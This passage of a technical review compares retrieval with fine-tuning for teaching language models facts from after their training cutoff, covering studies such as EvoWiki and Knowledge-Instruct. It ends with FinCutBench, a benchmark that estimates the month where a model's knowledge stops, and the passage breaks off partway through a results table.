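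These are the percentages of correct answers, with the chance-corrected accuracy in brackets:

| | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Orca 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 48.1 (31) | 35.3 (14) | 45.6 (27) |
| Retrieval | 87.5 (83) | 58.5 (45) | 87.6 (83) |
| Fine-tuned on the articles | 50.4 (34) | 21.9 (−4) | 51.1 (35) |
| Fine-tuned with ten paraphrases | 58.8 (45) | 39.2 (19) | 56.6 (42) |
| Fine-tuned on the articles, with retrieval | 81.0 (75) | 32.6 (10) | 82.0 (76) |
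| Fine-tuned with paraphrases, with retrieval | 83.0 (77) | 52.0 (36) | 82.6 (77) |

Corrected for guessing among four options, Mistral's closed-book score is (0.481 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.31, and its retrieval score is (0.875 − 0.25) / 0.75, or about 0.83.

Retrieval gave Mistral about 359 more correct answers out of 910. Fine-tuning on the articles gave it about 21 more, which is too few to rule out chance, and training with the paraphrases raised the gain to about 97. Llama 2 lost about 122 correct answers after fine-tuning on the plain articles, which left it slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

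### Answering questions about events the model never saw

Taken literally, Mistral's corrected closed-book score would mean that the model knew the answers to 31% of the questions about events after its training cutoff. Ovadia and colleagues explain the high score with examples of questions that a model can answer, at least partly, without knowing about the events.

One question asks for a key issue behind the 2023 United Auto Workers strike. The options are the quality of the cafeteria food, employee dress codes, stagnant wages with tiered employment, and the colour scheme of the factories. A model can choose wages without any information about the strike. Another question asks which environmental concern scientists raised after the 2023 Hawaii wildfires. Some knowledge of geography can make melting ice caps and rising temperatures look unlikely, which leaves air pollution and the correct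 answer, charred soil running off into the shoreline. The hurricane question needs no information from 2023, since Ida is the only option that happened in 2021. General knowledge of floods doesn't help with the question about Matthew Belk, which depends on the figure he used.

The chance correction can't remove this kind of informed guessing. For new facts, the model's own closed-book score is a better starting point than 25%. The share of the remaining questions that a method wins is then

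(new score − closed-book score) / (1 − closed-book score)

For Mistral, this comes to 76% with retrieval, 21% with fine-tuning with paraphrases, and 4% with fine-tuning on the articles alone. For Llama 2, it comes to only 36% with retrieval.

### Why the models learned so little from the articles

Ovadia and colleagues report that the training error dropped sharply after each pass, a sign that the models had memorised the text. But a model can memorise a sentence without being able to use the fact in it. For example, one of the articles covers the Indianapolis mayoral election of November 2023. A model that has memorised "Joe Hogsett, the Democrat already in office, won his bid for a third term" can finish that sentence from its opening words. This may not help it answer a question about who won in Indianapolis, because the question gives the election and asks for the name. Researchers call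 an extreme form of this problem the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" often can't produce "B is A".

Paraphrases help because they put the same fact in different words and positions. That version of the Hogsett passage begins with the date and the citizens of Indianapolis casting their votes, while two others begin with the mayoral election and call Hogsett the "sitting mayor" and the "incumbent Democrat". The more the order of names, places and dates varies, the more likely one version is to resemble the question. For all three models, accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases. The ten versions weren't always different, though. In Ovadia and colleagues' example about the International Emmy Awards, the first and third paraphrases are identical.

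The usual training method may also be inefficient in itself. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues, 2024), it treats the token in the training text as the only right answer. If the text has "incumbent", training also makes the model less likely to write "sitting mayor", although both are correct. The model needs many examples before these unwanted changes average out, and meanwhile they can overwrite other knowledge.

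Their alternative uses two copies of the same model. The teacher gets the document, a question and an answer, while the student gets only the question and answer. At each token of the answer, the student trains to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible tokens, so it changes little where the document makes no difference. With Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, this method could match retrieval on questions about short passages from Wikipedia, newspapers, Reddit and Amazon reviews. However, those passages weren't news from after the models' training cutoff, and retrieval remained competitive on questions that combine several facts.

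### Why fine-tuning made retrieval worse

All three models did worse with retrieval after fine-tuning than before it. On the plain articles, Mistral lost 6.5 points, Orca 2 lost 5.6 and Llama 2 lost 25.9. The store had not changed, so the models had become worse at using the retrieved text or more likely to ignore it.

Ovadia and colleagues suggest that the training made the models forget some of their other abilities. One of these is answering questions from a given passage, which depends heavily on training. Orca 2, which had instruction training, gained 42 points from retrieval, compared with 23 for the base Llama 2. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found a similar gap with Llama 3 8B. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after the model's March 2023 cutoff and put a description of the event in the prompt. The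 base model got 49% of the direct questions right, and 86% after training on 2,700 older questions that taught it to recall facts and reason in steps.

Two of the same Microsoft researchers led a follow-up, *Knowledge-Instruct* (Ovadia, Brief and colleagues, 2025), which shows how much the form of the training matters. Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.7% on a set of multi-step questions when given the correct news articles. After continued pre-training on the articles, it scored 66.1%, even with further training on 10,000 instruction examples to restore its conversational skills. After training on the same facts written as instructions and responses, it scored 80.0%. So fine-tuning doesn't have to damage a model's ability to answer from supplied text. Training on plain text doesn't always damage it either, since Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, went from 74.0% to 75.3% after continued pre-training.

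### Questions and store from the same chunks

The main weakness of the current-events test is that the store holds the same chunks GPT-4 used to write the questions. Ovadia and colleagues attribute retrieval's success partly to this one-to-one match. Every question has a chunk that answers it, probably in similar words, and the questions had to be specific, which makes the right chunk easier to find. At two questions per chunk, 910 questions need only about 455 chunks. The store has no older articles about previous floods or elections that the retriever could return by mistake. In StreamingQA, by contrast, the retriever searched 47.6 million passages, most of them from earlier years.

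Fine-tuning used the same chunks, so both methods had access to every answer. But an exact match between question and chunk helps a retriever much more than it helps a model that has to recall the chunk from its weights. The size of retrieval's lead is therefore specific to this test. Retrieval would probably lead on other tests too, because in StreamingQA the newer store raised the smaller reader's F1 by about nine points, while retraining raised it by 5.7.

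Tuning may have slightly inflated the retrieval scores. Ovadia and colleagues tried between one and five retrieved chunks, and no setting worked best across models and subjects. For a separate set of textbook questions, their main results report the retrieval score from whichever of the five settings did best on the test questions themselves. Mistral's anatomy score, for example, ranged from 61.5% to 68.1% depending on the number of chunks. If they chose the setting for the current-events test in the same way, 87.5% is somewhat too high, but by far less than its 37-point lead over fine-tuning on the articles. They also don't report a score for the model when it is given the correct passage, so it is unclear whether the retriever or the reader caused the remaining errors.

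### Did the ranking hold?

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used almost the same method on Wikipedia's pages about US events of 2024. To get questions that combine several facts, they had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 each write two per chunk, over 10,000 in total. These were much harder to guess, and Mistral 7B scored only 27.6% closed-book, close to chance. Continued pre-training raised this to 32.0% and retrieval to 65.4%.

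They also tried supervised fine-tuning, training the model on questions paired with answers, which scored 81.3% and beat retrieval. This result is hard to trust as a measure of learning from news. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same 200-token chunks. A passage that short holds only a few facts, so many test questions were probably very similar to training questions. The study is from 2026 but used Mistral 7B and two versions of Llama 2 7B, so it doesn't show how newer models behave.

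Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, used newer models and avoided multiple choice. They recorded 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, such as who was the world's richest person from a given day, and scored the answers by exact match. Llama 3.1 8B, with a cutoff of December 2023, answered 11.3% of the single-fact questions closed-book, 71.2% after fine-tuning on the new facts and 80.3% with retrieval. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. Retrieval had a far larger lead on questions about several dates at once, such as everyone who held that title in 2024, with 39.9% against 4.1% for fine-tuning. The best of three methods that edit individual facts in the weights scored 11.1% on the single-fact questions, about the same as the unedited model. The store again held exactly the facts behind the questions.

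The table shows these results, as percentages, beside those for the multi-step questions from Raghavendra and colleagues, such as one about the father of the singer with the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify.

| Test | Model | Closed-book | Trained on plain text | Trained on questions or facts | New text in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues, US events of 2023 | Mistral 7B | 48.1 | 50.4 | | 87.5 |
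| Raghavendra and colleagues, multi-step questions | Llama 3 8B with reasoning training | 27 | 39 | 55 | 71 |
| Yang and colleagues, US events of 2024 | Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 81.3 | 65.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, single dated facts | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.3 | | 71.2 | 80.3 |

In every test of both methods, putting the new text in the prompt beat training on the plain text by a wide margin. Training on questions or separate facts works much better than training on the plain text. It can come close to retrieval, or beat it when the training questions resemble the test questions.

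#### How far better training text closes the gap

Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, tested how much rewording the training text helps a model learn new facts. They used 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024, 468 questions about them, and the chat version of Llama 2 7B, which has a cutoff of September 2022. Continued pre-training on the articles alone improved accuracy only a little, as in the Microsoft test. Accuracy rose with the number of rewritten versions, up to 40 per article. Rewriting in four styles (simple, encyclopedic, terse, and questions with answers) worked better than plain paraphrasing, but was still a few points less accurate than retrieving whole articles.

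GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and the rewritten versions used for training, so some of the training material may have resembled the test. Without the versions in question-and-answer style, the result fell to about the level of retrieving chunks, which did noticeably worse than retrieving whole articles. Llama 2 could also write useful versions for its own training, and its plain paraphrases worked as well as GPT-4o's.

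Rewording was much less effective in *Knowledge-Instruct*. To ensure the facts were unseen, the Microsoft group invented 23 companies, had GPT-4o write product catalogues and financial reports for them, and asked 690 open-ended questions. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0% before training, 4.2% after training on the documents and 17.7% after training on 100 rewordings of each. It reached 81.8% after training on individual facts that another model had extracted, paraphrased and turned into replies to requests such as "Tell me a fact about" the company. A likely reason is that this training and the test both take the form of a conversation.

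*New News* (2025) tests the same idea with invented but plausible news items. Fine-tuning on the items worked much less well than placing them in the prompt, but the gap narrowed when the model trained on questions and answers it had written about the news. Training went worse when a news item came directly before paraphrases of it or questions about it in the training text. The model can then copy the answer from the item, so training may do little to make it store the answer.

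#### Training on the web instead of the right articles

All of these tests fine-tune models on the exact documents behind the questions, but a developer updating a real model has to train on whatever the web holds. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) did this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, training six open models of one to eight billion parameters on six billion tokens of web text from after their cutoffs. The test questions came from daily news, and only about 1% came from articles in the training text.

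Five of the six models improved on questions about events after their cutoffs, but the average gain was only 0.043 on an F1 scale from 0 to 1. In a follow-up test, the average gain was still 0.028 on questions from news that appeared after the last page of training text. The models can't have read about those events, so much of the improvement must come from something more general than knowledge of particular events, such as familiarity with recent names and topics.

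They also lost answers while they gained others. On true-or-false questions about later events, the seven-billion-parameter OLMo 2 corrected 25.3% of its answers and spoiled 13.1%. Öncel and colleagues pooled 191 pairs of these two rates, from different models and training settings, and found them closely linked:

share of answers lost ≈ 0.60 × share of answers gained + 0.025

They had no retrieval condition, so their results can't be compared directly with results from a text store. But adding a page to a store doesn't change the model's weights, so it can't cause this kind of loss.

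The main gap in the evidence is that none of these studies fine-tuned a model with more than about eight billion parameters on post-cutoff facts. Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a much larger model, but only closed-book, where it scored 14.8% on single facts, and with retrieval, where it scored 86.7%. The ranking has held from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but none of these studies tested it on the largest models of 2026.

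In the test by Liu and colleagues, retrieval made Llama 3.1 8B worse at answering questions about older facts. The test included 111 questions about facts from before 2024, which the models might already know. Llama 3.1 8B answered 46.0% of them correctly closed-book, 35.1% after fine-tuning and only 10.8% with retrieval. The store held nothing from before 2024, and the prompt instructed the model to answer only from the retrieved statements, so it was not supposed to use what it had learned in training. Its score on these questions rose to 50.5% when Liu and colleagues had it write down relevant events from memory and added these to the retrieved facts, as part of a larger system that also sorted the evidence by date.

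## Sorting facts into unchanged, changed and new with three dated copies of Wikipedia

Liu and colleagues had to score questions about older facts separately to see that retrieval hurt Llama 3.1 8B on them. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, *EvoWiki*, around this kind of separation. They compared copies of Wikidata and Wikipedia from three dates, sorted each fact as unchanged, changed or new, and produced 10,264 questions.

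Two earlier datasets used monthly copies of Wikipedia in a similar way. *Carpe Diem* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) built EvolvingQA from the copies of February to August 2023, mainly to test continued training of a small T5 model. Each question about an edited passage has an outdated and an updated answer. *GrowOVER* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2024) labelled sentences as unchanged, changed or new from August to December 2023, and kept the sentence each answer came from to score the retriever separately from the reader.

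### Three dates and a sorting rule

Wikidata stores facts as triples of a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Barack Obama, spouse, Michelle Obama). Each triple has its own identifier, so a program can look for the same one in copies from different dates. Tang and colleagues picked September 2021 as an early date whose facts models should know well, January 2024 as the approximate cutoff of popular models at the time, and May 2024 as the present. The rule works like this:

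| Kind of fact | Name in EvoWiki | September 2021 | January 2024 | May 2024 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | stable | value A | value A | value A | 3,819 |
| Changed | evolved | value A | value A or B | value B | 3,491 |
| New | uncharted | absent | absent | present | 2,954 |

Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in the experiments, has a cutoff of December 2023, so the new facts should be missing from its training text. The current values of the changed facts may not be missing. The rule accepts any change after September 2021, and 28 of the 32 months between the first and last copies come before January 2024. If changes happened at a steady rate, about seven in eight of these facts had changed before the cutoff, and both values may be in the training text. The old value of a changed fact in EvoWiki has therefore had much longer to appear in that text, but the current value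 is not always unseen.

### From a triple to a question

One new fact is that Greg Moriarty, an Australian civil servant, is an Officer of the Order of Australia. It counts as new because the triple (Greg Moriarty, award received, Officer of the Order of Australia) is in the May 2024 Wikidata and in neither of the earlier copies.

Each triple then had to match Wikipedia. All the questions are about people, and a triple passed if the page on its subject named its object, or the page on its object named its subject. For a new fact, the May 2024 copy of the page had to name the award and the earlier copies could not. For a changed fact, the earlier copy had to give the old value, and the new value could appear only from the copy where the change first showed up. The sentence naming the answer became the gold passage, and its page went into the text store.

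Finally, a template turns the triple into a clumsy question, something like "What is the award received of Greg Moriarty?", and GPT-4o-mini rewords it as "What award has Greg Moriarty received?" In the closed-book condition, the model answered "AACTA Award", an Australian film and television prize. With retrieved pages, it answered correctly.

Four computational linguists rated 180 of the finished questions on three-point scales. The average accuracy rating for single-hop questions, which need only one fact, was 97.9 out of 100 for unchanged facts, 93.3 for changed ones and 91.7 for new ones. Each average comes from 20 questions, so it can only rule out large problems. The raters attributed most of the inaccurate answers to noise in Wikidata.

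### New facts: mostly a matter of finding the page

The store in the main experiment holds about 15,000 Wikipedia pages, cut into chunks of 256 tokens. For each question the retriever hands the model 15 chunks. Tang and colleagues tried BM25 and Contriever, a vector retriever that learned from raw text without labelled pairs of questions and passages. These are the exact-match scores of Llama 3.1 8B on single-hop questions, followed by the error split for Contriever:

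| | Unchanged | Changed | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 31.61% | 6.96% | 10.84% |
| BM25 | 59.41% | 36.13% | 44.93% |
| Contriever | 77.90% | 48.99% | 72.69% |
| Gold passage | 86.87% | 75.24% | 83.52% |
| Gain from the store | +46.29 points | +42.03 points | +61.85 points |
| Retriever's loss | 8.97 points | 26.25 points | 10.83 points |
| Reader's loss or faulty question | 13.13 points | 24.76 points | 16.48 points |

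On new facts, retrieval from the store raises the score from 10.84% to 72.69%. The score is less than 11 points lower with Contriever than with the gold passage, but 38.59 points lower with BM25, using the same reader and pages, so the choice of retriever matters a great deal. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,135 single-hop questions about new facts and 1,337 about changed ones, so the margin of error is about three points at most.

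The accuracy lost by using retrieved text instead of the gold passage again comes from more than missed pages, because the gold passage is one short sentence while the retrieved text can be up to 3,840 tokens long.

Some of the 10.84% closed-book score will come from good guesses, and some may come from older facts that Wikipedia had only recently added.

### Changed facts: the shortfall is the old value

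With Contriever, Llama answered 72.69% of the questions about new facts correctly but only 48.99% of those about changed facts. For changed facts, the paper also gives a second score in brackets, whose meaning is clearer from the instructions to the raters than from the caption. The unbracketed score accepts only the current answers listed for each question, while the bracketed score also accepts the listed outdated ones. The difference between the two scores is the share of questions where the model gave an old value and no current one.

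| Llama 3.1 8B, changed facts | Current value | Current or old value | Old value only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.96% | 24.61% | 17.65% |
| BM25 | 36.13% | 53.78% | 17.65% |
| Contriever | 48.99% | 72.70% | 23.71% |
| Gold passage | 75.24% | 83.47% | 8.23% |

When old values count as correct, the model scores 72.70% on changed facts and 72.69% on new ones. With the gold passage, it scores 83.47% and 83.52%. The match to a hundredth of a point is luck, and Mistral 7B's scores are further apart (74.05% and 71.89% with Contriever). Still, the model finds and reads pages on changed facts about as well as pages on new ones, but it then gives the expired value in roughly a quarter of cases.

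The 26.25-point gap between Contriever and the gold passage on changed facts may therefore also overstate how badly the retriever does on them. Extra old answers account for 15.48 of those points, and the remaining 10.77 are almost exactly what Contriever loses on new facts.

Old answers became more common with retrieval, rising from 17.65% to 23.71%, so the model's memory can't explain all of them. On at least 6% of the questions, the model gave an old value with retrieval but not without it. As in the earlier store swaps, current pages still mention old values, and 15 chunks give the model many chances to pick one. The prompt asked for an answer based on the latest context, but that evidently wasn't enough. For the pianist Yundi, whose current labels in the answer key are EMI Classics and Warner Classics, the model with Contriever listed both, along with Deutsche Grammophon and Universal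 Music Group.

The same order appears in GrowOVER. For September 2023, Llama 2 7B with retrieval scored an F1 of 43.1 on unchanged facts, 38.2 on new ones and 24.9 on changed ones. Changed facts had the lowest score in each of the four months Ko and colleagues tested.

Larger models also give outdated answers. In the version of *EvoWiki* published in 2025, Tang and colleagues added GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. With Contriever, DeepSeek-V3 gave the current value on 58.41% of changed facts and only an old value on another 21.47%, slightly below Llama's 23.71%. Its closed-book scores are unusable because the paper prints the same figures for both models in every column, which must be a copying mistake. DeepSeek-V3 also came out in December 2024, seven months after the last Wikipedia copy, so the "new" facts may have been in its training text.

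### A bigger store

The main store contains only pages that answer some question in the test, which makes the right page easier to find. The same setup made retrieval look better than it should have in the 2023 current-events test. Tang and colleagues therefore added 370,000 randomly chosen Wikipedia articles to these pages, making the store about 25 times as large.

Contriever's score on new facts fell from 72.69% to 64.85%, and BM25's fell from 44.93% to 35.86%. For Contriever, the gain from the store shrank from 61.85 to 54.01 points and the retriever's loss grew from 10.83 to 18.67. The reader's loss stayed at 16.48 because the gold-passage score doesn't depend on the store. On changed facts, Contriever dropped from 48.99% to 44.28%, but the share of answers giving only an old value stayed at 23.71%. That makes sense, since the extra articles crowd out the right page but a random article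 is unlikely to contain either the old or the new value.

Even the larger store holds only about 6% of English Wikipedia's more than six million articles, so a system searching all of Wikipedia would probably lose more.

Other experiments have measured the effect of the store's size more directly. *When More Documents Hurt RAG* (2026) used 32 questions about the documents of Wyoming's transport department. It always kept the 16 documents that answer the questions in the store and added unrelated ones at random. As the store grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, the share of the top ten results that came from the right document fell from 76% to 28%. The share of all the relevant material that appeared in the top ten fell from 98% to 75%.

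Systems that search repeatedly can also do worse as the store grows. In *A New Role for Relevance* (2026), the best search agent's score fell from 84% to 79% when the store grew from 100,000 to a million documents, and the score of an agent built on BM25 fell from 77% to 69%. The added documents were long web articles with many accidental word matches. An earlier study of the BM25 agent found no decline with size, so the kind of text added seems to matter as well as the amount.

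The ranking of methods can also change as the store grows. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) kept the questions fixed and grew one store in 28 steps from 1,144 to 511,959 documents. An agent that browsed the files directly did best at first, but BM25 overtook it at around ten million tokens. In EvoWiki, Contriever was well ahead of BM25 at both store sizes, but a ranking measured at one size may not hold at another.

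### Questions that need two or three facts

Tang and colleagues also chained triples. In the example from their prompt, the first triple links Ksenija Zadorina to Russia, her country of citizenship, and the second links Russia to the Soviet Union, which it follows. GPT-4o-mini turns these into "Which entity does the country of citizenship of Ksenija Zadorina follow?" The question is allowed to name only the starting person, so it leaves out Russia.

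Retrieval almost stops working on these questions:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Changed, one fact | Changed, two or three | New, one fact | New, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 6.96% | 13.99% | 10.84% | 17.90% |
| BM25 | 36.13% | 13.85% | 44.93% | 15.47% |
| Contriever | 48.99% | 17.85% | 72.69% | 21.42% |
| Gold passage | 75.24% | 60.30% | 83.52% | 51.32% |

On new facts, retrieving from the store raises the score by 61.85 points for single-hop questions and 3.52 points for chained ones. BM25 scores lower than no retrieval. On unchanged facts, even Contriever scores lower than the closed-book model, at 19.37% against 22.17%.

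The reason is probably that the system searches only once, using the whole question. The retriever may well return a passage about Zadorina, but the passage about what Russia follows is a poor match for a question that doesn't mention Russia. The model then gets 15 chunks of mostly irrelevant text, which seem to keep it from giving answers it could have given from memory. More chunks don't help. In single-hop tests, the gains flattened out after 15 chunks and then began to reverse.

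Surprisingly, closed-book scores are higher for chained questions than for single ones, probably because many chains end in something easy to guess, such as a country. Reading is also harder, since the model gets nearly half the questions about new facts wrong even when given the gold passages.

A system that can search more than once should do better, and *LiveSearchBench* (2025) gives some idea of how much. It applies the same method to the Wikidata copies of May and August 2025. Its simplest questions ask for one new fact, such as the country hosting the ICLR 2026 conference. Harder ones give several clues that together fit only one answer, and the hardest also make a clue vaguer ("a Saudi Arabian club" in place of the club's name) and add a further step. Qwen2.5-14B answered 8% of the single-fact questions closed-book and 34.7% with ordinary retrieval. On questions with several clues,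 it scored 27% with ordinary retrieval and 38% after reinforcement learning taught it to run its own searches. With only 100 such questions, the 11-point gain could partly be chance. The trained version did slightly worse than ordinary retrieval on the single-fact questions (29.3%).

The several-clue questions in LiveSearchBench are less likely to mislead the retriever than EvoWiki's chains, because every clue describes the answer and gives the retriever more words to match. Single-fact questions are harder in LiveSearchBench, where the score of 34.7% is less than half of the smaller Llama's in EvoWiki. *LiveSearchBench* attributes this to rare and newly created subjects that few pages cover. EvoWiki excludes such facts because it keeps only those that a Wikipedia page states.

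### Checking the answer again, and training on the pages

Two common remedies did little for these scores. The first is self-critique, in which the model sees the question and its own answer, replies yes or no to whether the answer is right, and gives another if it isn't. On new facts, Llama with Contriever fell from 72.69% to 69.07% when it checked its answers against the same passages, and to 44.05% when it checked them from memory. Checking from memory also lowered the score for answers based on the gold passage from 83.52% to 51.10%, so on about a third of all the questions the model replaced a correct answer with a wrong one because its memory didn't support it. Checking BM25's answers against Contriever's passages raised the score from 44.93% to 69.87%, but using Contriever from the start scores higher.

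The second remedy is further training. Tang and colleagues trained Llama on the plain text of the 15,000 pages, on 552,000 questions and answers that Llama had written from them, and on the two together. Closed-book accuracy on new facts rose from 10.84% to 17.27% with the best combination, 55 points below retrieval. On changed facts, Llama gave the current value more often, up from 6.96% to 10.25%, but the old value rose by the same amount, from 17.65% to 20.94%. Current pages mention former jobs as well as present ones, so training on them teaches both.

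Combined with Contriever, the two kinds of training pulled in opposite directions:

| Llama 3.1 8B with Contriever | Changed | New |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.99% | 72.69% |
| Trained on the plain pages | 44.05% | 71.45% |
| Trained on questions and answers | 57.22% | 78.85% |

Tang and colleagues describe retrieval and training as reinforcing each other, but for questions about a single fact, this was true only of training on questions and answers. Training on plain text made the model worse at using what it retrieved, as Ovadia and colleagues had found with news articles. The question-and-answer result may be somewhat inflated, because the training questions came from the same pages that hold the test answers.

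EvolvingQA shows the same weakness of training over six months. Kim and colleagues updated T5-large each month on the changed parts of Wikipedia, using three different methods. For edited facts, the model gave the updated answer only 2 to 3% of the time and the outdated answer about as often. A retrieval system with a similar reader gave the updated answer 17 to 29% of the time and the outdated one 4 to 5%. T5-large is a small model that knew little before the updates, so the difference between the rates of updated and outdated answers is more informative than the rates themselves.

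### Edits that don't record an event

Comparing dated copies shows when somebody edited a page, which isn't always when the world changed. As their example of a "factual update", Kim and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a sentence ranking Alaska by size as if it were an independent country. The ranking changed from 16th to 17th between February and March 2023. Alaska's size hadn't changed, so an editor had presumably corrected the ranking, and a model that answers "16th" isn't out of date in the sense the test intends.

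EvoWiki has cases like this too. One question asks for the occupation of Ashley Neal, with "driving instructor" and "YouTuber" as the current answers and "association football player" as the outdated one. Neal was born in 1974 and retired from football well before May 2024, so the data may have changed only because someone tidied the entry. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that new entries can contain old knowledge. They add that models do poorly on recently uploaded facts even when the facts themselves are old, which would lower the closed-book scores on "new" facts for a reason unrelated to the cutoff. Their check against Wikipedia removes entries that only Wikidata has, but not old facts that both sites added late.

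It is hard to tell how common such edits are, because editors rarely give reasons. In *WiDiff*, Cortés, Ehrlinger and colleagues (2026) extracted the whole edit history of Wikidata up to June 2025, some 2.3 billion revisions, and note that a change may reflect a real event, a corrected error or vandalism. Wikidata lets editors mark one of several values as preferred. Only 4% of the preferred values come with a reason, most often that the value is the most precise (62%) and less often that it is the most recent (22%). A program that compares snapshots would count a more precise value replacing a vague one as a changed fact.

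Fame also differs between the three groups. The Wikipedia pages behind the changed facts average about 42,800 views, compared with 24,000 for new facts and 16,300 for unchanged ones. More famous people have longer pages and more coverage in training text, so part of any difference in results between the groups may come from how famous the people are.

Rewording the questions with a model may also affect results slightly. In *Test of Time* (2025), o4-mini rewrote multiple-choice questions about dated Wikipedia events. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 7.6 points lower on events after its cutoff with the original questions, and 5.0 points lower with the rewritten ones. GPT-4's accuracy was 1.0 point lower on events after its cutoff with the original questions, but 2.8 points higher with the rewritten ones. Shifts of two to four points can't account for the 21-point closed-book gap between unchanged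 and new facts in EvoWiki, but they are large enough to distort small differences.

*ViAdminShift* (2026) avoids the problem of edits by starting from a single real event with a known date, Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025. It stores the pre-reform answer for each administrative unit that changed and uses the unchanged units as the comparison group.

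## Finding the month where a model's stored knowledge ends

A test of unseen facts needs both the date of the event and the date when the model's knowledge stops. Most of the experiments so far took the second date from the developer. EvoWiki's new facts, for example, appeared between January and May 2024, after Llama 3.1 8B's stated cutoff of December 2023. But Meta released the model in July 2024, so the dates alone can't rule out that it trained on some text written after that cutoff.

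A more direct check is to ask a model about facts from many consecutive months, without supplying any text, and see when its accuracy drops. Li and colleagues did this for ten models with FinCutBench, published in November 2026.

### Two hundred questions a month

FinCutBench has 200 four-option questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. Half are in Chinese about the Chinese market and half are in English about the US market. Each month has 50 questions on each of four topics, which are economic data and policy, industries and supply chains, whole markets, and individual shares and funds. One August 2024 question asks on which day that month the S&P 500 closed lowest. The answer is 5 August, and the other options are the next three trading days.

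A question belongs to the month in which its answer became public, so July's inflation figure is in the August set. The model sees only the question and the answer options, and must pick one. Li and colleagues ask each question three times in separate sessions and average the results. They start with the model's release month and the 12 months before it, and add six earlier months at a time if they can't find a clear fall in accuracy.

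### From a falling curve to a date

Li and colleagues first check whether accuracy falls at all. They split the period at every possible month and look for a split where accuracy on the earlier months is higher than both the 25% expected from guessing and accuracy on the later months. Each extra split adds a chance of a false alarm, so they use a stricter statistical threshold to keep the overall risk at 5% or less per model.

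They then fit a curve with a high level, a straight decline and a low level. *Start* is the last month at the high level and *Boundary* is the first month at the low one. For a month t between them,

accuracy(t) = low + (high − low) × (Boundary − t) / (Boundary − Start)

A program tries every allowed pair of Start and Boundary months and keeps the pair that fits best. For Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, Start is October 2025 and Boundary is June 2026, so the fitted curve is halfway down in February 2026.

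A monthly score from 200 questions has a margin of error of up to seven points either way. Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell from 37.0% in January 2025 to 27.2% in February, a drop only just larger than chance would produce. To test how firm each date is, Li and colleagues redrew the questions at random 1,000 times and repeated the whole procedure. GPT-6 Astra's Boundary was June 2026 in 97.4% of the repeats. Haiku 4.5's was February 2025 in only 45.7%, and about one repeat in ten produced no Boundary. So it is reasonable to name a month for Astra, but only a period from mid-2024 to spring 2025 for Haiku 4.5.

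These ranges account only for random variation in which questions were drawn. If later questions were harder, every repeat would show the same false decline. Li and colleagues therefore gave the questions to four older Qwen2.5 models, released before any of the months compared. Their average accuracy fell by three to five points between the first and last four months, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell by 46.8 points. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash fell by 10.1 points and that of the older models by 3.9 on the same questions, so harder questions may explain more than a third of Gemini's decline.

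### Measured boundaries and stated cutoffs

| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Boundary | Middle 90% of repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | 30 April 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 16 Feb 2026 | June 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Oct 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 | March to July 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | Feb 2025 | Feb 2025 | July 2024 to April 2025 |
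| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Sept 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 | March to June 2026 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Oct 2026 | none | June 2026 | June to July 2026 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Aug 2026 | none | March 2026 | Feb to June 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | none | April 2025 | Feb to July 2025 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Feb 2026 | none | Dec 2025 | Feb 2025 to Jan 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | March 2026 | none | not found | |

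Li and colleagues conclude that the Claude and Gemini dates match closely and that OpenAI's are cautious. But a model that knew everything up to its stated cutoff month and nothing afterwards would have a Boundary in the following month, because Boundary marks the first month at the low level. Haiku 5.5 had already reached that level in its cutoff month, after declining for eight months. It probably missed many facts from spring 2026 that its stated cutoff should cover.

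Sol's four extra months are uncertain. The procedure requires at least two months at the low level and excludes months after the release month. Sol came out in July 2026, so the latest Boundary the procedure could give was June, and the true date could be later. It could also be earlier, since the English questions alone put it in March. The evidence that knowledge continues past the stated cutoff is stronger for Astra, whose June date was not at this limit and barely moved in the repeats.

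The date also depends on the subject. Haiku 5.5's Boundary was March 2026 for market movements, June for industries, and August for economics and policy, which was again the limit of what the procedure allowed. Widely reported news probably appears more often in training text than one day's closing prices do, so a builder who writes questions about famous events shouldn't rely on an average date.

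### When the models may decline to answer

Li and colleagues also gave five models the 1,800 questions from January to September 2026 with "I don't know" as a fifth choice.

| Model | Correct when forced to choose | Declined when allowed to | Correct among answers given | Correct among all questions, counting refusals as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.8% | 96.4% | 98.4% | 3.5% |
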